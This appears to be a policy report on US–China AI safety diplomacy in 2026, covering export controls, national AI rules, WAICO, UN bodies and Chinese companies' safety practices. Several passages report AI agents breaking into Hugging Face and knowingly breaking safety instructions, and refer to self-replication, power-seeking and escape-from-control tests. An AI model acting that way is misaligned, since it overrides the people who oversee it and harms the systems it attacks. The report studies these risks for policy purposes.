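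Singer's view is reasonable for measures that require little sacrifice, such as sharing testing methods, since both countries gain from them. It is less convincing for measures that require more. A Chinese company that delayed an important model for six months would lose customers, and Beijing seems to have little reason to order such a delay without getting something in return. McGuire's alternative, tightening controls until China bargains seriously, relies on pressure instead of concessions, but nobody has shown that it works either.

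### Why safety talk can look like containment

Xi complained in 2023 that Western countries led by the United States were carrying out "containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. American AI policy can easily look like part of this. American officials warn that advanced AI is dangerous, restrict the chips that Chinese companies need to build it, and also ask Beijing to explain how it tests its models.

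Bessent's remarks support the suspicion. A day after the Shenzhen meeting, he said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. A Chinese official could conclude that Washington equates safety with keeping China behind.

Beijing's public objections in November were similar, though they did not mention AI safety. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry accused the United States of "economic coercion" and of suppressing China's high-tech industries. The commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). In September, Xiao Qian had recommended against imposing new sanctions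 just before a meeting, and the United States issued this rule three days before one.

The Chinese are right that the chip controls are meant to preserve an American lead, because American officials say so openly. But that doesn't make the safety talks a pretext. The United States imposed its main chip controls in October 2022, before it had any government talks with China on AI risk, so it did not need the talks to justify the controls. An incident channel would also protect Chinese networks from American accidents.

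The suspicion could still do harm in an emergency. If American officials warned that a popular Chinese model was helping people make a virus, and asked the developer to withdraw it, Chinese officials would have to consider whether the Americans simply wanted to remove a competitor. The Chinese officials would be more likely to believe the warning if their own testers could repeat the result.

### Limits on researchers

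Both governments also make it harder for AI researchers to meet, though mostly for reasons unrelated to safety. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the United States. The authorities reportedly worried that travellers might reveal secrets, or that the Americans might detain an executive to gain leverage. Those who went anyway had to report their plans and, when they returned, say whom they had met.

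Those reports make it harder to speak frankly at an unofficial meeting, but they may also be a way for the scientists' concerns to reach Chinese officials.

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of Manus, an AI start-up, from leaving the country while it reviewed the company's sale to Meta. This was a commercial dispute, but other Chinese founders might now hesitate to accept an invitation to talks in San Francisco.

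American visa policy has been unpredictable. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Three months later Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, added a second site in Mexico City that year, partly because some researchers could not get American visas.

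In March 2026, NeurIPS published rules that appeared to exclude papers from many Chinese institutions under American restrictions. Chinese scientific organisations called for a boycott, and the organisers apologised and limited the rule to a much shorter sanctions list. American law had not required the broader rule, so the dispute arose from caution about the law.

People who attend closed meetings face some legal risk too. American export law generally exempts published research and talks at conferences open to the public. It gives less protection to unpublished technical details shared in private meetings, where unofficial dialogues usually take place. In January 2025 the United States added Zhipu AI to its Entity List, a list of organisations that need special licences to receive American technology. Zhipu's chief executive had signed the scientists' red lines in Beijing ten months earlier.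 An American can still discuss red lines with him, but giving his company unpublished technical information could now require a licence. Deliberate violations are punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

Chinese participants have to consider China's laws on espionage and state secrets, which are broad and vague. Foreign safety researchers would want to hear a frank account of a serious failure at a Chinese laboratory, but such an account might count as a state secret.

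Despite these risks, scientists from both countries met in London and Singapore in the spring of 2026, and Concordia AI's staff visited California in October. The risks probably affect who attends more than whether meetings take place. A professor who discusses published papers faces little risk, but an engineer who knows how an unreleased model fails has good reasons to stay at home.

### Does rivalry prevent agreement?

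If rivalry prevented agreement, the two governments should have made least progress while Washington was adding restrictions. In 2026 both happened at once.

| 2026 | Talks | American restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| May | Trump and Xi agree to hold talks on AI | Officials act to close a chip loophole for Chinese companies' overseas units |
| June | No known meeting | The order on Anthropic's models lasts 18 days |
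| September | The governments announce a dialogue and an incident channel | Chip controls remain outside the talks |
| October | China asks the United States to make good use of the dialogue | Federal civilian agencies must stop using Chinese AI |
| November | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen | The rule on rented computing power takes effect |

The US and Chinese governments reached their September agreement despite tensions reported beforehand. Rao (2026), in *Top US and China trade officials hold talks*, contrasted the two governments' friendly words with a harsher reality. Pao (2026), in *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks*, described a new dispute over the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker.

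China's reactions also suggest that it wants to keep the two subjects separate. In October its commerce ministry condemned the American ban on Chinese AI and, in the same statement, called for using the AI dialogue. In November it threatened countermeasures over chips but asked for consultations. Two days later Xi and Trump had a notably warm meeting in Shenzhen, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

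The same fear may have produced both the restrictions and the talks, so this does not mean that restrictions help the talks. The hacking abilities of Mythos gave the United States a reason both to talk to China about misuse and to keep China from getting such models.

The agreements so far have not required the US or China to give up a chip, reveal a model or delay a release. Even a government determined to win the race could want a warning about a runaway agent. The events of 2026 therefore show that rivals can agree on communication, but they are much weaker evidence of whether rivals could agree on limits. The US and China have not agreed on any limits for frontier models.

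Bessent argued that competition has nothing to do with the rule that a human must be involved in major military operations. That is probably true of nuclear weapons, but less convincing for drones or cyberattacks, where an AI system that doesn't wait for a person may have an advantage.

The dialogue also has not yet faced the full effect of the November rule. Data centres that already provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and the tariff truce ends on 10 January. If operators begin to cut off Chinese customers, Beijing will have to decide whether to retaliate, perhaps by restricting rare earths again. It could also cancel an AI meeting, which would do China less harm. If Chinese officials keep attending AI meetings after the cut-offs begin, that will be better evidence than anything from 2026 that the two governments can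 separate safety from competition.

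## Do different ways of governing AI prevent agreement?

Different ways of governing AI make agreement slower and narrower, but they don't prevent it. The EU, the United States, China, Japan and India disagree about which harms matter most and who should write international rules. But two governments can warn each other about an AI agent that is out of control without having the same laws. In practice, agreement is also difficult because the officials in Washington and Beijing who can make promises about frontier models rarely know how to test them.

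### One model under five sets of rules

Suppose a large developer finishes a frontier model in December 2026 and wants to offer it as a public chatbot in all five places. In the developer's tests, the model finds serious flaws in banking software. It also frankly answers questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings.

| | What is binding? | Who enforces it? | What counts as harm? | What must the developer do before release? |
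|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The AI Act | The European AI Office, for general-purpose models | Harm to health, safety and rights, including large cyberattacks and loss of control | Test the model, reduce serious risks and notify the office |
| United States | State laws, such as California's; federal testing is voluntary | State authorities | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control in California; mainly hacking at federal level | In California, publish a safety framework and a report on the model |
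| China | Rules for public AI services | The Cyberspace Administration | Forbidden content, discrimination, data leaks and cyberattacks | Pass a security assessment and file with the regulator |
| Japan | A 2025 AI law without penalties, and general laws | Ministries, mostly through advice | Crime, leaks of personal data and copyright violations | Nothing specific to AI |
| India | General laws, and rules on deepfakes | The technology ministry and the courts | Deepfakes, fraud and other illegal content | Nothing specific to AI |

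In Europe, the banking flaws would matter most. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a "systemic risk", so the developer would have to try to make the model misbehave and reduce any dangers this revealed. The developer would not need permission to release the model, but since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to fine companies that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The EU has postponed the act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants, by 16 months.

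American federal officials would also care about the model's flaws but could not require access to it. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and a classified process decides which models count as "covered". Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this as the first federal framework for classified evaluation of frontier models. Brookings is more critical because the order gives no purpose for the access except deciding whether a model is covered. The company could decline and release the model anyway, but Washington could still intervene under export law, as it did in June with the order that took Anthropic's models offline.

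In China, the Tiananmen answers would probably stop the release. The Cyberspace Administration uses its filing system to clear chatbots for public use, and the national standard for the security assessment lists political content as the first risk. The banking flaws might also cause trouble, because Chinese guidelines on AI emergencies from September 2025 treat a model that shares hacking techniques as a content problem, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

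The same newsletter summarises an article in *Science* by Chinese lawyers and company experts, who say that China's rules cover AI services but exempt research and the open release of models. The developer could therefore fail the assessment for its chatbot and, in principle, still publish the model's weights. The scientists who met in London in April would consider publishing the weights the more dangerous choice. The lawyers and experts also recommend more caution with frontier models.

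China may take a while to close this gap. When lawmakers revised the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, they added an article on AI that creates no new duties for developers. An earlier issue of AI Safety in China found no rush to pass a general AI law.

Japan and India would let the company go ahead. In March 2024 the Indian government told companies to get permission before releasing unreliable AI models, but after the industry complained, it dropped the requirement within two weeks.

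Countries' AI rules differ a lot but rarely conflict. China does not forbid the hacking tests that Europe requires, and a company could offer a separate Chinese version of its AI that refuses to discuss Tiananmen. Governments could therefore agree on a few procedures without changing their laws. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes such a proposal from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. It borrows from private international law, which lets a court in one country deal with a contract made under the law of another. Countries would share a vocabulary, a reporting form and thresholds for urgent cases, but keep their own rules. The proposal was modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which American and Soviet warships followed common signals while their governments remained enemies.

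### One word for safety and security

Any shared vocabulary has to account for the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security. In English, safety usually means protection from accidents and faults, while security means protection from people who intend harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that the double meaning often makes it unclear which extreme risks a Chinese writer has in mind.

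The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out that English is one of the few languages that separate safety and security. German, like Chinese, has a single word for both, *Sicherheit*.

Translators differ on whether to use "safety", "security" or both. The official English version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, by the Chinese standards committee TC260, has "AI safety" in its title and "safety and security risks" in a heading. Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, uses both words in the title of ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*.

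Suppose the American and Chinese governments signed an agreement to "ensure the safety of advanced AI models", with *anquan* for "safety" in the Chinese text. American officials might think China had promised to test whether its models could escape human control or help someone make a virus. Chinese officials might think they had kept the promise by protecting the models from hackers and stopping chatbots from criticising the Communist Party. Each government could then accuse the other of misunderstanding the agreement.

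The second interpretation is realistic. Alvin Graylin's contacts close to Chinese regulators said that in practice, safety meant security and control of information. Regulators paid little attention to biological misuse, and companies' priorities largely left out loss of control.

Chinese documents are broader than this. Version 2.0 of the framework, from September 2025, covers loss of control as well as nuclear, biological and chemical misuse. But the framework is only guidance, so it is better evidence of what Chinese officials have considered than of what they enforce. Ding also noticed that a safety benchmark from a research academy under the industry ministry included tests for a desire for power in April 2024, but that an update a year later covered only false statements.

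Similar wording can make two countries look closer than they are. Chinese developers signed a pledge to test their models, and its English version promised "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw the pledge as a sign of surprising consensus with Western companies. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) welcomes dialogue on catastrophic risks but warns against overlooking how Chinese authorities view AI.

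Negotiators can avoid most of the confusion over *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", by naming events instead of goals. The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*, has no such double meaning, and a rule against models copying themselves is equally clear in both languages. The September agreement between Washington and Beijing refers to risks, benefits and incidents, so it doesn't depend on the word *anquan*.

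The word "incident" could cause a similar problem, though. The Chinese emergency guidelines sort AI incidents into four levels, and the most serious level includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. If fake videos on an American website set off protests in a Chinese city, Beijing might send an urgent warning, which Washington would probably regard as a request for censorship. Agreeing on ten examples of reportable incidents, written in Chinese and English, would help more than another definition.

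Better translation can't remove every difference. Guo and Zhang (2026), who work in Beijing and Geneva, argue that governments use the same words while regulating different things, and that rivalry alone does not explain this. The imagined release supports their argument, since European regulators would examine what the model could do while Chinese regulators would examine what it said. The argument applies less to emergencies, because an AI agent that has broken into a power company is the same problem under either way of governing AI.

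### Who should write international rules?

China wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI, while the Trump administration rejects international control of the technology. The G7 countries wrote the Hiroshima code among themselves before inviting others to support it. India wants developing countries to have a larger voice.

Each of these positions suits the government that holds it. The United States leads in AI and has the most to lose from rules that other countries could vote for. China can expect support from many developing countries at the UN, where each has one vote. The G7 members are allies and can agree on a text more quickly among themselves.

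China has also created its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reported 37 members soon afterwards, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Pakistan. By November there were 38, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). CLAWS (2026), an Indian military think tank, noted that the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan had not signed. Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* reports that India did not join either.

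WAICO will have a council that makes decisions and a secretariat in Shanghai that carries them out. The council can admit observers, so a country could attend without joining. The organisation's main tasks are training people, spreading AI technology and supporting the UN. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026. China was the first country to do so. The organisation was not yet fully operating.

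Some American policymakers see WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, according to Tsinghua CISS. Chinese officials say WAICO will complement the UN. Graylin thinks the American policymakers are right about China's intentions but the Chinese officials are right about what the organisation will do, so he recommends Western countries take part as observers. This seems sensible, because observers would learn early if WAICO began to write safety standards, and they would give up very little.

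Participants in a Brookings discussion were more dismissive. They considered WAICO mostly for show and said it had few African participants. The claim about African participation is hard to accept, since ten of the 29 original signatories were African.

Many governments have avoided choosing between the groups. Kazakhstan joined both WAICO and Pax Silica in the summer of 2026. Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam and Laos belong to WAICO and support the Hiroshima process, while Kenya belongs to WAICO and to the network of safety institutes that includes the United States. Officials from these countries could share one group's testing methods or incident reporting form with the other.

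India's absence from WAICO is more revealing than Japan's, because its stated aims are close to India's own. India probably objects to China leading the organisation, rather than to helping developing countries. India also stayed out of an AI declaration by the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security group to which both India and China belong. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* contains the text, which names nine member states but not India.

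The most formal agreement on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is a treaty, so it binds those that ratify it. Japan signed it in February 2025 and the EU ratified it in May 2026, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database. The page does not list China or India. A treaty about democracy was never likely to attract China, and this one deals more with individual rights than with the dangers of frontier models.

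### What the UN did in 2026

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss that evidence. Neither body can impose rules on a country or company.

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint the 40 panel members whom the secretary-general had recommended. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records the American objection that both bodies were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but distrusted the Russian nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank.

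China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia all voted to approve the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, but they wanted different things from it. The Chinese representative asked it to treat help for developing countries as a core issue. The British representative wanted it to publish its rules for handling evidence and disagreements.

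Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July. According to UN (2026), the main difficulty the report describes is that governments need evidence before they act, but clear evidence may arrive too late. The report estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15%, and all other countries roughly 10%. The panel made no policy recommendations because its chairs feared that recommendations would politicise the evidence.

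The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN members could attend, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. More than 60 ministers came. Despite its vote in February, the United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about economic growth and adopting AI.

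The chairs' summary is mostly about closing the gap between rich and poor countries, building skills, and protecting human rights and children. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) likewise presents the meeting as a response to the gap between the two AI superpowers and everyone else. The Dialogue is due to hold a second session in New York in May 2027 but has no mandate to meet after that. The panel's members, however, serve until February 2029.

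The panel has been more useful for AI safety than the Dialogue. In September it published a short study of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that three conditions for loss of control had occurred together: an AI system with the wrong goal, the ability to pursue it and surroundings that let it. The panel said that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control. It also gave governments a common definition of loss of control, which they could use in an incident channel.

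Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Readers should know about such ties, though the September study doesn't seem to favour OpenAI. It concluded that people had neglected basic cybersecurity and that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly break safety instructions.

### Do mismatched agencies explain why promises stall?

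Leaders can agree on AI safety but have nobody able to carry out the agreement. The Asia Society, an American non-profit, calls this the "expertise-authority gap". It argues in a paper that, in both governments, the people who understand frontier models often lack power, and the powerful agencies often don't have the skill to test them.

Suppose the two governments promised to test new models for help with biological weapons. Bessent could make the promise for the United States because he leads the talks, but the Treasury can't test models. CAISI has the most experience testing frontier models of any American agency, but it can't order a company to hand over a model or delay a release. The National Security Agency (NSA) has more influence, but few people would want an intelligence agency to run a technical exchange with China. The Energy Department's laboratories have tested Anthropic's models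 in secret since April 2024, but those tests were for nuclear and radiological dangers.

China's foreign ministry or commerce ministry could make the promise, but neither can give orders to the internet regulator, the industry ministry or the army. Many of the country's experts on extreme risks work at institutions such as Shanghai AI Lab, which have no power over companies. China's AI safety association links these institutions but does not test models itself.

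The US government has an experienced tester that can't stop a release. China's regulator can stop a chatbot, but it lacks a comparable tester. China might therefore carry out a simple promise faster, because its regulator could add a biological test to its existing assessment. The United States would need a new law or the companies' consent.

Staff changes make cooperation harder still. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to compare results with CAISI would not have known whom to ask or what CAISI could share.

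The Asia Society paper calls mistrust and competition "fundamental" and doesn't claim that bureaucracy matters more. It uses bureaucracy to explain why talks stall even when leaders want them to succeed. According to the paper, the two governments will need at least one or two years to build a useful process, which would probably begin with the misuse of AI in hacking and biology.

The slow progress since September fits this argument. Trump and Xi's governments agreed within days of their first exchange to create an incident channel, but by early December they had not said who would run it. In Lima, by contrast, Biden and Xi could promise human control of nuclear weapons without help from model testers.

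Other cases suggest that mistrust matters more than poorly matched officials. The paper attributes the collapse of the Geneva talks mainly to the generalist diplomats and security officials who ran them. But Britain and China sent better-matched officials to their 2025 AI dialogue, and there has been no public sign of a second round. The safety institutes in the international network also mostly lack power over companies, yet they have run three joint tests because their governments trust one another. Well-matched agencies probably help governments carry out agreements more than they help them reach agreements.

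Mistrust and bureaucracy can also make each other worse. Chinese researchers say they need access to American models to assess them properly, but American officials may see this as an attempt to obtain the technology. When CAISI works closely with American companies, Chinese officials may conclude that the companies have become part of the US national security system.

### Is culture the obstacle?

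China's rules on political content partly reflect that it cares more than Western countries do about order and the authority of the state, and less about individual rights. People often explain Western countries' other disagreements with Asian countries in the same way, but this contrast explains little about them.

Domestic AI rules differ within both the West and Asia. The EU and China both impose binding duties on developers, while the US federal government, Japan and India rely mainly on voluntary measures for frontier models. Internationally, Japan works with the G7, and India has kept its distance from China's new organisation.

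Governments' positions on AI also change much faster than their countries' cultures do. In 2024 the United States and China each led a General Assembly resolution on AI, and each supported the other's. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention that September. Less than 18 months later, under a different president, it was one of two countries that voted against the UN panel.

Surveys that compare experts across these countries are scarce. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. The typical answer was about 30 years among researchers from Asia and 74 among those from North America. This is a difference in forecasts, not values, and the earlier date would give the Asian researchers more reason to worry. The survey is too old to show what the researchers think now.

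The UN's more recent consultations, held before the Geneva meeting, drew over 1,500 written submissions from around the world. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. The main division was between governments and everyone else, not between East and West, although people who chose to write to the UN aren't a representative sample.

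Individual specialists often agree across borders, as the joint statements by Western and Chinese scientists show. After Xi spoke about safety in Shanghai in July, a leading AI safety researcher joked that the remarks "could have been written by me". Agreement is weaker among the people who build and regulate Chinese models, if Graylin's contacts are typical. They focus on the harms their government punishes, and American companies would probably do the same under those rules.

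Most of the disputes have a more specific cause than culture, and some have a fairly simple remedy.

| Dispute | Main cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether political speech is an AI risk | Values | Leave it out of safety agreements |
| Whether the UN should lead | Interests | Use the UN for evidence and smaller groups for technical work |
| Whether help for poorer countries comes before safety | Interests | Provide training and computing power together with safety tests |
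| Who tests models and who can delay them | Institutions | Name one agency on each side and give it authority |
| Which events deserve a warning | Institutions and language | Agree on examples in both languages |

The dispute over political speech is the hardest to settle because neither side sees its position as negotiable. Western governments fear that a broad safety agreement with China could make censorship look like a normal part of AI safety. They can avoid this by limiting an agreement to narrow topics, such as viruses or AI agents that escape human control. Avoiding it would be much harder with an international safety certificate for chatbots, because a Chinese regulator could refuse to approve a model that discussed Tiananmen, and an American company could refuse to sell a censored version.

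## Has dialogue changed what governments and companies do?

Dialogue has probably influenced what Chinese officials and researchers write about AI safety, but there is little proof that it has changed how any company builds or releases a model. Official US–China talks resumed in 2026, apparently more because of one AI model than because of years of meetings.

It is hard to prove that dialogue changed policy because some policy follows almost every meeting. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, counts a dozen unofficial discussions between Chinese and Western groups since 2023. If they were evenly spaced, a policy announced on a random day would come, on average, about two months after the most recent one, even if the discussions had no influence on it. AI models also became much more capable in those years, which could have led to the same policies.

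Three questions help to separate influence from coincidence:

- Did officials or companies reuse wording from the dialogue?
- Have participants explained how an idea got from the meeting into the policy?
- Would the change probably have happened anyway?

The answers are rarely conclusive, because two texts may be similar only because both borrow from an older source, and participants like to think their meetings mattered. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) interviewed 33 former officials for a history of Joe Biden's China policy and warns of "perhaps self-aggrandizements" in their accounts.

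### The 2024 nuclear statement

By April 2024 the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and seven months later Biden and Xi affirmed nearly the same thing in Lima. The United States, Britain and France had already promised human control of their own nuclear decisions in 2022, so American officials didn't need the experts to suggest it. If the experts changed a government's position, it was more likely China's.

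Julian Gewirtz, the former White House China official, told ChinaTalk that he and other Biden officials pushed hard to get AI safety onto the leaders' agenda and that Beijing at first gave them "the cold shoulder". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, also raised AI with Foreign Minister Wang Yi. According to Gewirtz, Beijing changed its mind because it saw little downside and the world was looking to the two powers for leadership.

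Gewirtz was talking about AI safety in general and did not mention the expert talks. The talks could still have helped, because a Chinese official deciding whether to accept the American wording could have asked the Tsinghua team, which had discussed the subject for years. Only the people involved can say whether this happened.

The leaders might well have made the promise without the expert talks, since it required little of either country. The talks' most likely contribution was to show beforehand that Chinese specialists could accept the principle.

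### Loss of control in Chinese policy

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is a guide to AI risks and ways to reduce them. The standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency centre released the second version in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei helped.

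Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that version 3.0, from September 2026, added loss of control. But version 1.0, from September 2024, already included a brief warning that AI might copy itself, seek power and try to seize control from humans. In version 2.0 the drafters put human control at the top of a list of principles and suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

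The warning in version 1.0 is the best textual evidence that IDAIS influenced Chinese policy. Six months earlier, the scientists in Beijing had drawn their first two red lines against AI systems that copy themselves and those that seek power. However, Western researchers had written about both dangers for years, and the drafters could have read that work.

In September 2021, two years before the first IDAIS meeting, an expert committee of China's science ministry called for AI to remain "always under human control", the Carnegie Endowment found. Xi's use of the phrase in 2026 therefore doesn't show that the scientists at IDAIS influenced him.

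Chinese policy may also have influenced the dialogues. Version 2.0 called for developers to keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data. Seven months later, the scientists in London recommended removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models.

The most direct testimony comes from Zhang Ya-Qin, one of the four founders of IDAIS, who said that its statements had been "a critical and credible source of references for many governments", including China's, as they wrote policies and regulations. He is quoted in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the organisers' account of the Venice meeting.

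Zhang is in a good position to know but has an obvious stake in the success of IDAIS, and the account names no policy or official. Using a statement as a reference could mean copying a proposal into a regulation or just putting the statement in a briefing folder.

Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, made a more modest claim at the Paris summit in 2025: that Chinese scientists kept in close contact with foreign colleagues and that the International AI Safety Report had received much attention in China, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*. This is easier to believe, though attention doesn't necessarily change policy.

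When Matt Sheehan asked people involved in version 2.0 what the new material on safety meant, they said the subject was on the agenda but they didn't yet know what they thought about it. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese thinking had changed largely in response to the technology, and partly because groups inside China had promoted the issue. The drafters also wrote in their preface that technological breakthroughs "beyond expectation" had driven the update, according to Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*.

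Some of the groups Sheehan mentions may have got their ideas from talks with foreigners. The scientists' meeting in Shanghai was only about seven weeks before version 2.0 came out, and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, met Chinese officials privately around that time, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. A document with so many contributors was probably almost finished by then, so earlier contacts would have mattered more.

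Even without IDAIS, Chinese officials would probably have addressed loss of control in their policies, though perhaps later or in vaguer terms. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* is more sceptical, finding that academic debates seem to have had limited influence on Chinese policymaking.

It is also unclear how much Chinese leaders worry about losing control of AI. DigiChina's *Forum* calls Xi's July 2026 Shanghai speech his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, but casts doubt on whether he meant what foreign safety researchers mean by it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked the loss-of-control risks of very advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it considered them unlikely in the near term.

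The framework is not binding, but Chinese officials can turn parts of it into standards fairly quickly. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks. A new working group on AI safety standards first met in March 2026 under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. Zhou called for ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. If the group writes a standard for testing for loss of control, it will be easier to tell whether the scientists' ideas affected what companies have to do.

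### More safety research

Chinese research on frontier AI safety has grown quickly. In its 2026 *State of AI Safety in China* report, Concordia AI counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia AI identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Lab co-wrote roughly one paper in ten.

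Comparing two single months could be misleading, but the longer trend is similar. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 papers a month and 11 key groups. Monthly output therefore nearly quadrupled in about two years. Some of this increase may only reflect growth in AI research as a whole.

Foreign influence on the research is easy to see. The title of a Chinese paper from December 2024, *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, matches the language of the Beijing statement. Nathan Labenz, an AI podcast host, attended the launch of a safety research centre at Tsinghua in July 2026. He reports in Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* that speakers named centres in Berkeley and London as models and presented work that drew on Western groups and Britain's AI Security Institute.

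Researchers can learn most of this without attending a dialogue, because Western groups publish their papers. Labenz also heard that a large Chinese technology company has an AI agent that reads American discussions of AI safety and writes a daily report on them. The spread of ideas is therefore much better evidence for the value of publishing safety research than for that of private meetings.

### What Chinese companies promise and do

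Three Chinese companies eventually joined the 2024 Seoul commitments on AI safety. Seventeen endorsed a separate set of Chinese safety commitments, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

The promises did not immediately change much. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, and that DeepSeek was missing from the second round of Chinese commitments. Labenz's best guess is that Chinese companies leave standards to the government and would consider it presumptuous to publish their own.

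The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine had results by the day of release, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested more models privately. The 3.6% figure also includes releases from years when few developers anywhere published such results. Concordia AI, which counted companies instead of models, found that five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluations with at least one release in the year to June 2026.

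Companies have done more since then. The measures below come from Thorbecke's December column.

| Company | Recent measure | Signed in Seoul? |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | An 81-page report on its Hy4 model, with outside tests for frontier risks | No |
| DeepSeek | An outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control | No |
| Moonshot AI | Weaker hacking abilities in Kimi K3.1 Pro | No |
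| Zhipu AI | Security reviews before a staged release of GLM-5.3's weights | Yes |
| Alibaba | New safeguards for its latest flagship model, with the more powerful version kept closed | No |

The Seoul commitments do not appear to have caused these changes. The companies that signed should have moved first, but four of the five never signed, and Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to publish independent tests for frontier risks. Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data, according to *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026).

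Zhipu is the company most likely to have been influenced by dialogue. Its chief executive signed the Beijing red lines, and co-founder Tang Jie recently said that AI systems able to improve themselves would require international cooperation. But Zhipu may have been reacting to what its model could do, or to the Chinese government, whose officials have announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use.

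Pressure from regulators is probably the better general explanation for Chinese companies' safety work. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules rather than as a research priority of their own. If so, foreign scientists would influence these companies mainly by persuading Chinese regulators, who could require safety tests.

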